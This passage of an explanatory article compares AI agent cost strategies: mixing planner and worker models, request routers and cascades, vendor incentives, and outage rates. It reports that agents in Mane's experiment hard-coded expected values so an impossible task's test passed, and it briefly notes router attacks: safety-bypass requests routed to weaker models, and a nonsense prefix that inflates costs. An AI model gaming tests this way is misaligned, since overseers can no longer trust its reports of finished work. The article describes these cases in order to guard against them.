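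The comparison between the cheapest and the most expensive run is weak evidence for this, because the two runs had different planners as well as different workers. The Decoder attributes the gap between the workers' bills almost entirely to price, but it also reports that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens in total, while the run with Opus and Composer used 2.6 billion. Dividing each run's cost by its tokens gives an average of 72 cents per million for GPT-5.5 and 52 cents for the mix. The GPT-5.5 run therefore cost about 1.4 times as much per token, but it also used 5.7 times as many tokens, which the worker model's price doesn't explain.

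A team could save most of the money without mixing models. Using Grok 4.5 in both roles cost $1,928, or $8,637 less than GPT-5.5. Pairing Opus with Composer cost $589 less than using Grok alone, and pairing Fable with Composer cost $306 more.

A fairer test of mixing keeps Opus as the planner and changes only the worker. Cursor came close to this by also running Opus 4.8 on its own, which cost $5,153. Opus with Composer cost 74% less. Fable 5 on its own cost $20,057, nine times as much as Fable with Composer. These figures favor mixing more than any others in the experiment, but Cursor graded the two solo runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusions about their quality.

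The comparison also used only one task, with one reported run for each combination. Bai and colleagues found twofold variation between attempts at the same bug fix, and variation of that size could account for the difference between the two runs with Composer. Fable's planning cost slightly less than Opus's, despite a token price about twice as high, but its workers used several times as many tokens. Fable may have given worse instructions, or the difference may have been due to chance.

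Cursor also has an interest in the result because it sells Composer. Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model as well, since SpaceX recently bought Cursor's maker. GPT-5.5 was in the comparison only because Cursor had dropped the newer GPT-5.6 Sol after its runs got out of control. Lin acknowledges most of these limits and says the comparison that matters is between Cursor's new agent software and its old version, which ran on the same combinations of models.

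After four hours, the old software's runs ranged from 11% to 77%, and its Grok run had produced over 70,000 conflicting edits before Cursor paused it in the second hour. The new run with Grok produced fewer than a thousand in four hours. Cursor's changes included having planners record their decisions in shared documents and adding a neutral agent to settle conflicts. With Opus and Composer, the old software reached 97% with 19,013 lines of code, while the new one reached 100% with 4,645. Using cheap workers on a job of this size may therefore require good coordination software.

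Cursor also experimented with reviewers. Some received the worker's full record, some only its output, and some only the code as it stood. Others ran on different models. Lin reports that no single method caught everything, but that methods that missed different problems worked well together. He suspects that this did much to keep quality high. Review cost much less than the work it checked. Lin doesn't say how many errors each kind of reviewer found, so it's hard to know whether changing the model helped more than changing what the reviewer read.

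### Choosing models for the roles

Cursor assumed that the strongest model should plan. The clearest counterexample comes from *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026), which tested all 81 pairings of nine models as planner and solver. The planner decided what to do, and the solver used search tools to look up the facts. The test used 199 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one article.

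Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest of the nine models but the worst planner. With Opus as both planner and solver, the system answered 31.71% of the questions correctly. With Ministral 3 8B, a small open-weight model, as planner and Opus as solver, it answered 74.27% correctly. The scores differed because Ministral passed questions to the solver, which searched for answers, while Opus usually answered from memory without calling the solver. The choice of solver therefore made almost no difference when Opus was the planner.

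This system depended on the planner to delegate but did nothing to make it do so, so the result doesn't show that small models plan better. A firmer instruction to delegate, or software that always ran a search, might well have reversed the ranking. But a developer who simply put the best model in charge would have built a bad system without knowing why.

On MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, one model answered each problem and another criticized the answer. When Opus answered, accuracy varied by less than three points across the nine critics, so there was little reason to pay for an expensive critic.

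Hua and colleagues also report that the most expensive combination cost 13 to 32 times as much as the cheapest at similar accuracy. The 32-fold figure comes from a benchmark on which the agent had only one role, so it doesn't really reflect mixing. An open-weight Qwen model filled that role as well as Opus did.

Jiang and colleagues compared four models in all 16 combinations of planner and worker. On SWE-bench Lite, a bug-fixing benchmark, GPT-5.4 planning for the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 scored 44 points higher than teams using only one of the two models would have scored at the same cost. With the roles reversed, the pair scored eight points lower than such teams. Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 scored 36 points lower than single-model teams of those two models would have at the same cost. On questions about financial documents, where all four models scored about the same, the assignment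 of roles hardly mattered. Jiang and colleagues conclude that mixing models helps when they differ enough in ability on the task and each gets the role it is better at. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) likewise reports that, among three models tested on operating websites, mixed pairs generally did better than same-model pairs.

These rankings would be hard to guess. Hua and colleagues asked a strong language model to recommend combinations from descriptions of the models, and its recommendations did badly on HotpotQA. Testing all 81 pairings was fairly cheap, at $51.90 on HotpotQA and $123.87 on MathQA. A search method that gives more test questions to the better-performing pairings came within a point of the best accuracy and saved 62% to 76% of the cost of testing everything. A team also needs a few hundred questions with known answers, which may be harder to get than the money for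 testing.

### Savings compared with what?

Several reports of large savings compare a mixed team with one that uses the strong model in every role. Zettl and Gosmar's results show why this comparison can mislead.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, built a team of three agents that answers questions by searching. One agent decides whether there is enough evidence, another searches and the third writes the answer. In one setup, all three used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. In the other, only the deciding agent used it, and the other two used a Llama model with 3 billion. The mixed team did about as well, cost 41.8% less and was 31.6% faster. The Llama model's tokens cost a fifth as much as the Qwen model's, so it must have handled about half of the team's tokens.

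Feng and colleagues had trained the agents together by reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful results, so the small models had been trained for these roles and with these partners, unlike a model that a developer buys from a vendor and uses as is. The team of agents also had little advantage over a single agent. In another of the researchers' experiments, one trained 7-billion-parameter agent answered 42.1% of the questions correctly on average, and the better of two all-7B teams answered 43.8%. The researchers don't give the single agent's cost, but it may well have been better value.

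*Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) introduces UniMASO, a method that automatically searches for the best combination of model and instructions for each role. It could choose among three sizes of Qwen and two of DeepSeek. The resulting team averaged 70.40 over five benchmarks, compared with 69.79 for a team that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every role, also with tuned instructions. The UniMASO team cost 85.2% less.

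Their results also include a single DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with tuned instructions, which scored 68.25 and cost 30.65 units, about the same as the mixed team's 30.92. The mixed team's 85% saving is relative to the all-DeepSeek team, which cost 208 units. Compared with the single agent, the mixed team is about two points more accurate at almost the same cost. That is still a better result than Zettl and Gosmar's mixed pipeline. The comparison excludes the cost of the search, which matters less the more often a company uses the finished team.

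Choosing the instructions and models together was important. When Cai and colleagues tuned the instructions first and assigned the models afterward, the score fell to 66.39 and the cost doubled. Evidently, instructions that suit one model may not suit its replacement. The search tended to assign the 9-billion-parameter Qwen to summarizing and organizing material, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reasoning and checking.

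Splitting work between roles often adds more cost than the improvement is worth, even when every role uses the same model. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares single agents with planner-worker pairs that used the same model, on business software such as ServiceNow. The split helped weaker models a little, mostly on harder tasks, but the single agent was consistently better value for money.

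### Why the results disagree

The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement, but not why a cheap worker seemed to do so well at Cursor. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested cheap models in different roles on 200 long programming tasks from ProgramBench. In each task, the agents get a program they can run but not read, along with its documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. A lead agent could hand parts of the job to helpers. The researchers varied which parts it handed over and which of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) did the work.

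Teams made up entirely of Sol, the strongest of the three models, did better than Sol alone but cost three to seven times as much, so even on long tasks, shorter records didn't make up for the extra text. When Sol led and the much cheaper Luna helped with planning, the team got 47.5% of the all-Sol team's improvement for 13.9% of the added cost. Teams in which Luna wrote the code did worse than Sol alone and cost more. Having Luna do the testing made essentially no difference.

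"Planning" means different things in this experiment and Cursor's, so the results don't directly contradict each other. In both, the strong model makes the important decisions. Cursor's planners make the design decisions and give the orders. Samway and colleagues' planning helpers run the original program, try out its options and report what they find, and Sol then decides what to build and writes all the code. These helpers are more like the reading model in the library example than like Cursor's planners.

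The remaining difference is that Composer could write good code from instructions and Luna could not. This may be because the agents started with different amounts of information. SQLite's manual describes in detail what the program should do, whereas agents on ProgramBench have to discover much of that by experiment. Samway and colleagues found some support for this explanation on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark that supplies a library's file layout and the outline of every function. There, writing the code was the most useful task to delegate. But Commit0-Lite has only 16 tasks, and current models solve nearly all of them.

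The cheap models may also differ in ability. The Decoder reports that Composer 2.5 matches GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on benchmarks, at a tenth of the price of Opus 4.8. Haiku, in contrast, solved only 52.5% of Zettl and Gosmar's classes, while Opus solved 90.2%. A model that is cheap because it is much weaker has a much lower *q* in the break-even formula than one that is cheap and nearly as good.

The size of the job also matters. Zettl and Gosmar's tasks fit easily into one call, so a plan added text without making any new task possible. A job that takes billions of tokens has to be divided even if one model does all of it, so the extra text is largely unavoidable and the only decision left is which model should do each part.

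Finally, Cursor gave the strong model the role that used few tokens, while Zettl and Gosmar gave it the role that wrote the program. No experiment has varied all of these conditions one at a time, but the evidence suggests that a mixed team is most likely to save money on a large job with a precise specification, when the cheap model is good enough to do most of the writing. On a short job, or one where the cheap model often fails, a single strong model is probably better.

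### Judgment and labor

In *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, Mane (2026), a software engineer at the streaming company Philo, recommends choosing a model for each step based on the kind of step more than its difficulty. Mane calls a step judgment if it involves deciding what is correct, and labor if it involves carrying out something already specified. If nobody can write a test for the step's result before it runs, the step is judgment. Mane recommends giving judgment steps to the strongest model and labor steps to the cheapest model that passes the test.

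In the library's conversion program, deciding how to handle records with no author is judgment. Once the planner has decided to fill the field with "Unknown", applying that rule to every record is labor. Mane warns that some steps only look like labor. An instruction to update one setting to match another may require deciding which is right, and a cheap model will confidently pick one.

Mane's rule fits some of the experiments well. Zettl and Gosmar did the opposite, giving both planning and reviewing to the weaker model, and lost accuracy. Cursor followed much the same rule as Mane. Samway and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with it. Their agents could test new code by comparing it with the original program, so writing it would count as labor under the rule, but using Luna to write it still lowered the score. Having a test in advance is apparently not enough if the model can't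 do the work.

A test also has to be hard to cheat, because a worker can pass its own test without doing the work. Mane set up a programming task that was impossible to complete properly, so an honest agent would have to report a failed test. In 10 of 13 configurations, the agent wrote the expected value directly into the code, and the test passed. All 13 used models from a single family, which Mane doesn't name, so the result is weak evidence of how often other models would do this.

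Mane's remedy is a rule that "nothing reviews itself". Whoever wrote the specification checks the result and returns a verdict of pass, fail or escalate. Unresolved disputes go to a stronger model instead of repeating the same loop. Cursor's SQLite experiment also had safeguards. The agents didn't know about the final test suite, and Cursor's staff checked afterward whether the agents had taken shortcuts.

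Checking the worker's output can use up the savings if the strong model reads everything the worker read, because the team then pays the strong model's price for those tokens. Mane therefore has the reviewer read only the specification and the code changes, which are usually much shorter than the record of how the worker made them. The reviewer may then miss a problem that appears only in the record. Mane also tracks how much of each model's work reviewers accept without changes, because a cheap model's output can get slightly worse after an update without causing errors that the software would report.

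## Choosing a model request by request

Requests to a single role can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the library also has an agent that answers readers' emails. One reader asks when the library closes on Fridays. Another wants to renew a book from a different branch on a card that has since expired. A small model can answer the question about Fridays but may well get the renewal wrong. If the library uses one model for every email, it either overpays for the easy ones or risks mistakes on the hard ones.

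Software can instead choose a model for each email. A router predicts from the request which model will be good enough, and only that model answers. A cascade has the small model answer every request, scores the answer, and passes the request to a stronger model if the score is below a threshold.

### How the two mechanisms work

To route an email, the software estimates how likely each model is to answer it correctly and what the answer will cost. The estimate of quality usually comes from a small classifier that has learned from past requests, for which the team knows which models succeeded. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, proved that the best router for a given budget picks the model with the highest value of

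estimated quality − λ × estimated cost

and needs a further rule only to settle ties. The number λ expresses how much quality the owner will give up to save money.

Suppose each email and its answer are 1,000 tokens long. An answer then costs 2.4 cents from Opus 5.5 and 0.06 cents from Haiku 5.5. If a correct answer is worth 20 cents to the library, λ is 1/20. For the question about Fridays, the router might estimate a 98% chance of success for Haiku and 99% for Opus. The scores are then 0.977 and 0.87, so Haiku answers. For the renewal, it might estimate 60% for Haiku and 95% for Opus. The scores are then 0.597 and 0.83, so Opus answers.

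A cascade can examine Haiku's answer, so it doesn't need to predict how well Haiku will do. The score may come from a separate classifier, from tests if the answer is code, or from asking the small model several times and measuring how well its answers agree. Asking the model how confident it is costs less but is unreliable. *Doing More with Less*, a June 2026 survey by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, reports that models tend to be overconfident and that some studies found their stated confidence no better than chance for this purpose.

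If a call to the strong model costs 1, the expected cost of a cascade is

*r* + *v* + *e*

where *r* is the price of the small model's answer, *v* is the cost of checking it and *e* is the share of requests that go on to the strong model. With a small model at 2.5% of the strong model's price and 30% escalation, the cost is 0.025 + 0.30, or 0.325 before checking.

Checking can use up much of the saving. If Haiku checks each answer by reading the email and reply and writing a 100-token verdict, *v* is about 0.01. If Opus does the same, *v* is about 0.42 and the total rises to 0.74.

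A router that sent the same 30% of requests directly to Opus would avoid the cost of Haiku's discarded answers. The total would be 0.3175 plus the cost of the router, which is hardly less than the cascade's 0.325. The difference was larger when Haiku cost a fifth as much as Opus, at 0.44 for the router and 0.50 for the cascade. Cheaper small models have therefore removed most of the cascade's cost disadvantage, but someone whose request escalates still has to wait for two answers.

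### Wasted calls and missed errors

The cost formula leaves out how well the check works. Suppose Haiku answers 1,000 emails and gets 300 wrong. Three checks that each escalate 300 emails would have the same escalation cost but very different results:

| Check | Wrong answers escalated | Right answers escalated | Wrong answers sent to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairly good | 200 | 100 | 100 |
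| Random | 90 | 210 | 210 |

Escalating a correct answer wastes money on a call to the stronger model, but accepting a wrong answer lets through an error that may do far more harm. A higher threshold for accepting answers reduces missed errors and increases wasted calls, so the best threshold depends on the harm from a missed error and the price of a wasted call.

Escalation saves money when the price of the strong call is less than the cost of an error times the chance that the small model is wrong times the chance that the strong model would correct it. If an error costs the library 20 cents and Opus would correct four out of five errors, the library should escalate any answer with more than a 15% chance of being wrong. If an error costs $5 in staff time, the threshold drops to 0.6%. Few checks can reliably show that an answer's chance of being wrong is that low, so the library would do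 better to send every request to Opus.

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) found that published routing methods usually combine error and cost into a single score, which can't separate an expensive but harmless choice from a cheap but wrong one. Some requests are beyond every available model, and escalating those adds cost without producing a correct answer.

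Missed errors may affect some users more than others. If small models do worse in less common languages or with nonstandard writing, a router that minimizes cost could unintentionally give worse answers to people who write that way. Moslem and Kelleher also describe a test in which routers that relied on the category of a request sent attempts to bypass safety rules to weaker, less safe models. Other researchers they cite found that a short string of meaningless text at the start of a request could make a router choose the expensive model, so an outsider could deliberately run up the owner's bill.

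### FrugalGPT and RouteLLM

FrugalGPT, an early system that Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced in 2023, is still a common point of comparison. It is a cascade that tries models from a fixed list in order, and a small language model scores each answer until one passes. Its developers reported cost savings of 59% to 98% at about the accuracy of the best single model. Varangot-Reille and colleagues found that it did worse in several later comparisons. A much simpler method, which measures the gap in probability between the small model's most likely first token and the next most likely one, worked just as well.

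RouteLLM, a router from 2024, learned mainly from people's votes on pairs of answers in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. It chose between GPT-4 and Mixtral, a weaker open-weight model. It made up half the difference in quality between them by sending only 13.4% of requests to GPT-4, whereas random routing would have needed to send 49%. But in a later comparison that Varangot-Reille and colleagues cite, a version of RouteLLM did no better than random routing.

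Both systems date from when GPT-4 was the strong model, so their savings don't help much in estimating what a team could save now. They did show that many requests don't need the strongest model. Later work has concentrated on the harder problem of identifying those requests.

### Why the estimate of quality matters most

Dekoninck and colleagues presented cascade routing, which combines routing and cascading, at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. After each answer, the software updates its estimates and considers every model it hasn't tried. It can start with the strong model, skip a model, go back to a cheaper one or stop. An ordinary cascade can only continue up its list or stop.

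They tested the method on RouterBench, a collection of questions with stored answers from 11 models. To simulate better and worse estimators, they added different amounts of random error to the true quality and cost of each answer. The scores below are average quality over a range of budgets.

| Method | Accurate estimates | Poor estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random mix of the best-value models | 70.5 | 70.5 |
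| Routing | 83.3 | 72.5 |
| Ordinary cascade | 84.3 | 69.7 |
| Cascade routing | 87.3 | 74.2 |

Better estimates mattered much more than the choice of method. With poor estimates, the ordinary cascade did slightly worse than the random mix, which chooses models regardless of the request.

Whether routing or cascading works better depends on when good information becomes available. In one test, Dekoninck and colleagues used Qwen models that specialized in either mathematics or programming, and told the router which benchmark each question came from. Routing scored 58.2 and an ordinary cascade 47.0, because the subject of the question was enough to pick the right model. Cascade routing did no better than routing.

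On SWE-Bench, the benchmark of real software bugs, the useful information came after a model proposed a fix, when the fix could be tested. With ten models, routing scored 40.5, the same as the random mix, an ordinary cascade scored 38.5, and cascade routing scored 54.2. The ordinary cascade scored lowest even though the tests were perfectly accurate. A test gives only a pass or a fail, so the cascade could either accept every first attempt or keep trying models until a fix passed, even when none of them was likely to succeed. Cascade routing also estimates whether the next model is worth trying.

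The large gain on SWE-Bench depended on using the benchmark's own tests to judge each fix. A programmer with a new bug report doesn't have those tests and would have to write some. On general knowledge and reasoning questions, where the quality estimate came from the probabilities the models assigned to their own words, cascade routing beat the best alternative by at most slightly more than one point.

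### CRE-Router

A more recent system shows how this works with a practical estimator. In *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026), Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues describe CRE-Router, which they designed for companies that run open-weight models on their own processors. It works in two stages:

1. Before use, the software sorts training questions into clusters by similarity of meaning and measures each model's error rate and running time on each cluster. It then assigns one model to each cluster, within a limit on time that the owner sets.
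2. When a cheaper model answers, a small classifier reads the question, the answer and the answer's length. If it judges the answer more likely wrong than right, the strong model answers again.

The main test used a pool of nine models and 201 mathematical problems from telecommunications. Moslem and colleagues also rebuilt FrugalGPT with the same models and a matching limit on time per token.

| System | Correct | Time per token | Time per request |
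|---|---|---|---|
| CRE-Router | 67.4% | 21.5 ms | 194 s |
| Qwen3-30B alone, with reasoning | 67.3% | 29.0 ms | 214 s |
| Gemma 4 26B alone, without reasoning | 66.3% | 26.3 ms | 36 s |
| FrugalGPT | 54.8% | 22.8 ms | 44 s |

CRE-Router matched the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, the strong model it escalates to, with 26% less time per token. The entire answer, which is what a user waits for, took only 9% less time. Gemma without reasoning was about as accurate as either and finished in a fifth of the time. The router sent many questions to models that reason at length because its limit applied to time per token, regardless of how many tokens a model wrote. The router also needed three processors to keep its three models loaded, while each single model ran on one.

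When Moslem and colleagues limited the time per request instead, CRE-Router solved 62.3% in 28 seconds and Gemma solved 66.3% in 36 seconds. They acknowledge that a single model is a strong alternative in that case.

Compared with escalating the same number of answers at random, the classifier raised accuracy on the telecommunications problems from 62.5% to 64.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gain was larger on multiple-choice questions about telecommunications, from 70.5% to 73.5%. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the classifier raised accuracy from 77.0% to 83.1%, but escalating the longest answers reached 84.1%. A team should therefore try a simple rule like that before training a classifier.

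CRE-Router can learn only from questions with known answers, and its clusters don't adapt if users start asking about something else. Huawei funded the research and employs several of the researchers.

### What the 2026 surveys conclude

Moslem and Kelleher conclude in their survey that a good router can outperform even the strongest single model, because models have different strengths. They also find that results are hard to compare across studies, which use different measures, sets of models and definitions of cost. In their tables of methods tested on the same three benchmarks, every method beats at least one alternative in its own study's evaluation. They both helped develop CRE-Router, which the survey presents as an answer to some of the field's problems.

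They also describe routing collapse, in which many routers choose the most expensive model more and more often as the budget grows, even when a cheaper one would do. These routers predict a score for each model, and when the scores are nearly equal, a small error can change the choice.

Varangot-Reille and colleagues are more concerned with the resources needed to build and maintain a router. One benchmark covers 112 models and about 16,000 questions, so labeling it meant collecting and grading about 1.8 million answers. Every new model has to answer all the questions too. Removing 30% of the models, those with redundant abilities, made no difference to the routing. Varangot-Reille and colleagues warn that a router can consume more resources than it saves, and they recommend comparing any router with a random choice, the best single model and an ideal choice made with hindsight.

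Most routers also become outdated when the available models change. Some newer designs, including CRE-Router, can add a model without retraining, though they still need to test it on sample questions. New models and large price changes come every few months, so a team that has to retrain its router to add a model may spend much of the savings from routing on upkeep.

### A current router and the ideal choice

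Zettl and Gosmar also tried a simple router on their programming tasks. Haiku 5.5 classified each task as needing a small or a large model. The chosen model, Haiku or Opus 5.5, then wrote the program in one call. The router had no training and no examples of tasks on which Haiku had failed.

It sent 98% of the function runs and 86.7% of the harder class runs to Haiku, and 28.8% of all the runs it sent there failed. It also wasted 48.6% of its calls to Opus on tasks that Haiku alone had solved every time.

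| Choice of model | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Always Opus | 93.8% | $0.0198 |
| Haiku as router | 71.4% | $0.0046 |
| Ideal choice for each task | 94.3% | $0.0098 |

An ideal router would send each task to whichever model solved it more often, which nobody can know beforehand. It would have solved slightly more tasks than Opus alone at half the cost per solved task, so better routing could have helped a lot.

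The router, however, did no better than choosing at random. It solved 55.3% of the class runs, compared with 52.5% for Haiku alone and 90.2% for Opus alone. It sent 13.3% of those runs to Opus, and sending the same share at random should have solved about 57.5%. The router was cheap only because it nearly always chose Haiku. Zettl and Gosmar note that a trained router might do better, but they didn't test one.

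A cascade might suit such tasks better if the team has good tests. Haiku alone failed about 30% of the runs, the same as the escalation rate in the earlier example. But nearly all the failures were on classes, and a class cost Opus about four times as much as a function. Redoing the failed runs with Opus would therefore cost about 42% of the all-Opus bill. Haiku's runs would add 4%, more than its list price suggests because it writes more tokens. The total is about 46% of the all-Opus bill, compared with the 32.5% that the formula gives if every request costs the same. Teams should therefore measure escalation by its share of spending, not by the number of requests. The 46% estimate assumes that the tests catch every failure, which a real project's tests rarely do.

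### Routing inside an agent

Most of this research is about single questions, but an agent's steps depend on one another. If a small model chooses a poor search query at step 3, every later model works from the wrong pages. *AgentRouter* (2026) criticizes earlier routers for treating each call as independent, because the choice of model at one step affects the quality of the context at the next step.

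Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. If each of 40 steps has a 99.9% chance of succeeding and any failure ruins the result, the run succeeds 96% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds only 67% of the time. Agents can often recover from a mistake, so the real effect is usually smaller. But a router that seems accurate on single questions may be too unreliable for a long run.

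The first prompt also contains little information about what later steps will require. When the librarian asks for a recommendation on catalogue software, nobody yet knows whether step 20 will be copying a price or reconciling two contradictory contracts. Shriyash Upadhyay, founder of the router company Martian, said that even sophisticated routers have difficulty predicting the best model from a user's first prompt, according to 潘's Chinese-language article *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, which draws on reporting by the technology news site The Information. Upadhyay also said that impressive benchmark scores don't always carry over to actual use.

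Choosing a model again at every step would use newer information, but each switch can lose the prompt cache. Intermediate steps are also hard to score. A search query that misses the best product may look sensible, and the error shows up only much later, if at all. If the step is an action, such as sending an email, the cascade has to score it before the software carries it out, because a stronger model can't undo it.

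AgentRouter is designed to solve some of these problems with a small classifier that assigns each step to one of four levels of model, based on five features of the step. In tests on 2,400 agent runs, it cut costs by 72% and lowered quality by less than 3%. Independent comparisons are difficult because most benchmarks don't cover step-by-step routing. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) notes that even when router benchmarks include SWE-Bench, they treat each bug as a single question for one model. They can't test choosing a different model for each search, analysis or correction along the way.

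Programming agents mostly use simpler rules. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of such agents' source code, found that ten used several models, mainly to save money, and two used only one. Aider uses a weaker model for summaries and short descriptions of code changes. Cline lets the user set one model for planning and another for acting. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover can restart the task with a different model when an attempt fails. This is a cascade over whole runs. The user still pays for the entire failed run, but the next model doesn't have to work from the first one's mistakes.

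### Company claims and the sale of OpenRouter

Companies report larger savings than most controlled results would suggest. AT&T said it had cut the cost of coding and some other AI tasks by as much as 56%, with a 2% decline in quality. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) attributes the figures to an interview AT&T vice president Mark Austin gave to The Information. AT&T used routers from LiteLLM, which assess each task's complexity and send simpler ones to cheaper models. The company also plans to raise the share of employees' requests sent to open models from 40% to 60–70%.

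The 56% is a maximum, not an average. The 2% decline in quality is hard to interpret without knowing how AT&T measured it, and there could be a few serious errors among thousands of routine requests even if the average decline is small.

Cognition, which makes AI programming agents, claims that its router matched Claude Fable 5's score on a programming benchmark at 35% lower cost. According to 潘, the router uses Cognition's internal tests to identify what each agent does well, and a "sidekick" agent handles the simpler work. Because the system combines routing with a division into roles, the claim doesn't show how much each contributed to the result.

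Other figures that vendors attribute to routing have little to do with choosing a model for each request. Palantir reported a 97% saving when its tool moved one task from GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, but a company could get the same saving by changing the model once. Palantir's customer McCarthy Building said it had used 60% fewer tokens than a year earlier. However, routing mainly changes the price of tokens rather than the number used, and Palantir's tool also rewrites prompts and blocks duplicate requests.

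OpenRouter, which connects customers to many vendors' models, offers an automatic router that runs on technology from the startup Not Diamond. Customers set their preference between cost and quality on a scale from 0 to 10. In mid-2026 the router chose Google's inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 10% of the time. These shares give some idea of what customers wanted and how the router responded, but they don't show how often it chose the right model.

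In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter. Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, reports that Stripe confirmed the deal without disclosing a price, and cites press reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. Months earlier, investors had reportedly valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion (Fortune, *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter*, 2026). The reported price suggests that Stripe expects a lot of AI spending to pass through such services. The price isn't evidence that automatic routing works well, because OpenRouter also sells access to models that customers choose themselves. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, suggests that the business could become a commodity.

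### When the router's owner also sells models

A router's owner may profit more from some choices than from others. A company that charges by the token and sells its own models has a reason to send requests to them, or to send too many to its most expensive one. A company that charges a flat monthly subscription instead saves money whenever it sends a request to a small model. OpenAI introduced many people to routing when it released GPT-5 in ChatGPT, which switched between models according to the complexity of the prompt. OpenAI chose the model, sold the subscription and paid for the computation.

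The problem could spread as more model makers build routers. According to Mills, Meta, which develops its own models, is reportedly working on a competitor to OpenRouter called Switchboard and may use it to reduce its own AI costs. Cursor would have a similar conflict of interest if it ran a router that could choose Cursor's Composer model. A company that runs an independent router isn't necessarily neutral either. If it earns a percentage of what customers spend, it gains little by finding them the cheapest adequate model.

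Providers have a real incentive to skew their routers, though none of this shows that a particular company has done so. Moslem and Kelleher describe a 2025 mathematical analysis by Mahmood of some of the consequences. In the analysis, a provider chooses the routing policy, and a user who gets a poor answer can ask again or give up. When the models that are cheapest for the provider aren't the most useful to the user, the best policy for the provider differs from the best policy for the user. In the most extreme case, the provider gains by making its models slower, because frustrated users send fewer requests and so cost less to serve.

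A business customer can guard against this by requiring a record of which model answered each request and what it cost. It can then send a small random sample of requests to both the small model and the strong one, and have someone grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. For the library, a few hundred emails would be enough to reveal a large difference in quality, and the extra Opus calls would cost less than $10. Finding rare but expensive errors would take a much larger sample.

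## Outages, withdrawn models and switching to a second supplier

A model can become unavailable for five main reasons, and the reason determines what a team can use instead.

| Cause | Usual warning | Usual length | What can replace the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at the vendor or its cloud | None | Minutes to hours | A model on other servers |
| Rate limit: the customer has used up its allowance for the minute or day | An error message | Seconds to a day | Any model with a separate allowance |
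| Retirement of an old model | Weeks or months | Permanent | The vendor's newer model, after testing |
| Closure of the customer's account | Sometimes none | Until the two sides settle it | Another vendor's model |
| Government order | Sometimes none | Weeks or longer | Another model or another vendor, depending on the order |

Retirement is the most predictable of these, but it can still be disruptive. A team whose prompts and tests depend on an old model, like one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed, must finish rewriting them before the vendor turns the model off. A vendor may also close an account without notice, for example if it decides that the customer has broken its terms of use. The customer then loses access to that vendor's models of every size at once.

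### How often vendors fail

Ookla, which measures internet performance, analyzed US users' reports on the outage site Downdetector. It counted 51 "high-signal disruption days" for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in the first quarter of 2026, up from six in the same quarter of 2025 (NoCode.tech, *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year*). A day counts when a service draws more than ten times its own median daily number of reports (ICTbusiness, *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

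The total counts each service's days separately, so a date on which two services failed counts twice. It is also based on user complaints, which depend on how many people use a service as well as how often it fails. Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025. If Ookla took the median over all 471 days of its data, a fast-growing service would pass ten times its median much more easily at the end of the period than at the start, even if its servers were equally reliable throughout.

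The vendors' own status pages give a better idea of how long the services were down. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Claude's API, which other companies' software connects to, was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April, with roughly 20 hours of disruption. By early September the 90-day figure had improved to 99.5%, or about 11 hours of disruption, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. OpenAI's APIs were at 99.94%, or 1.3 hours. The chat products were less available, at 99.4% for claude.ai and 99.64% for ChatGPT.

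These figures also have limits, because vendors calculate them and average them over all customers and models. OpenAI reported that a network failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT and the API for some users on July 23, in two waves spread over nearly seven hours. Yet OpenAI's APIs showed only 1.3 hours of downtime for the 90 days that include July 23, presumably because partial failures are only partly counted. On September 4, OpenAI's page also showed 100% uptime for its programming agent Codex, one day after the company had logged elevated errors in four parts of Codex.

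### Two suppliers or four

A supplier that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 3.7 hours in an average 730-hour month. Adding suppliers can lower or raise the system's downtime, depending on whether they can replace one another.

Suppose each of *n* suppliers has availability *a* and they fail independently. If any one of them can do the job, the system is available 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ of the time. If the job needs all of them, the system is available only *a*ⁿ of the time.

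| Arrangement, with each supplier at 99.5% | Availability | Down per month |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 99.5% | 3.7 hours |
| Two, either of which can do the job | 99.9975% | 1.1 minutes |
| Two, both required | 99.0% | 7.3 hours |
| Four, all required | 98.0% | 14.5 hours |
| Four required, each with an independent backup | 99.99% | 4.4 minutes |

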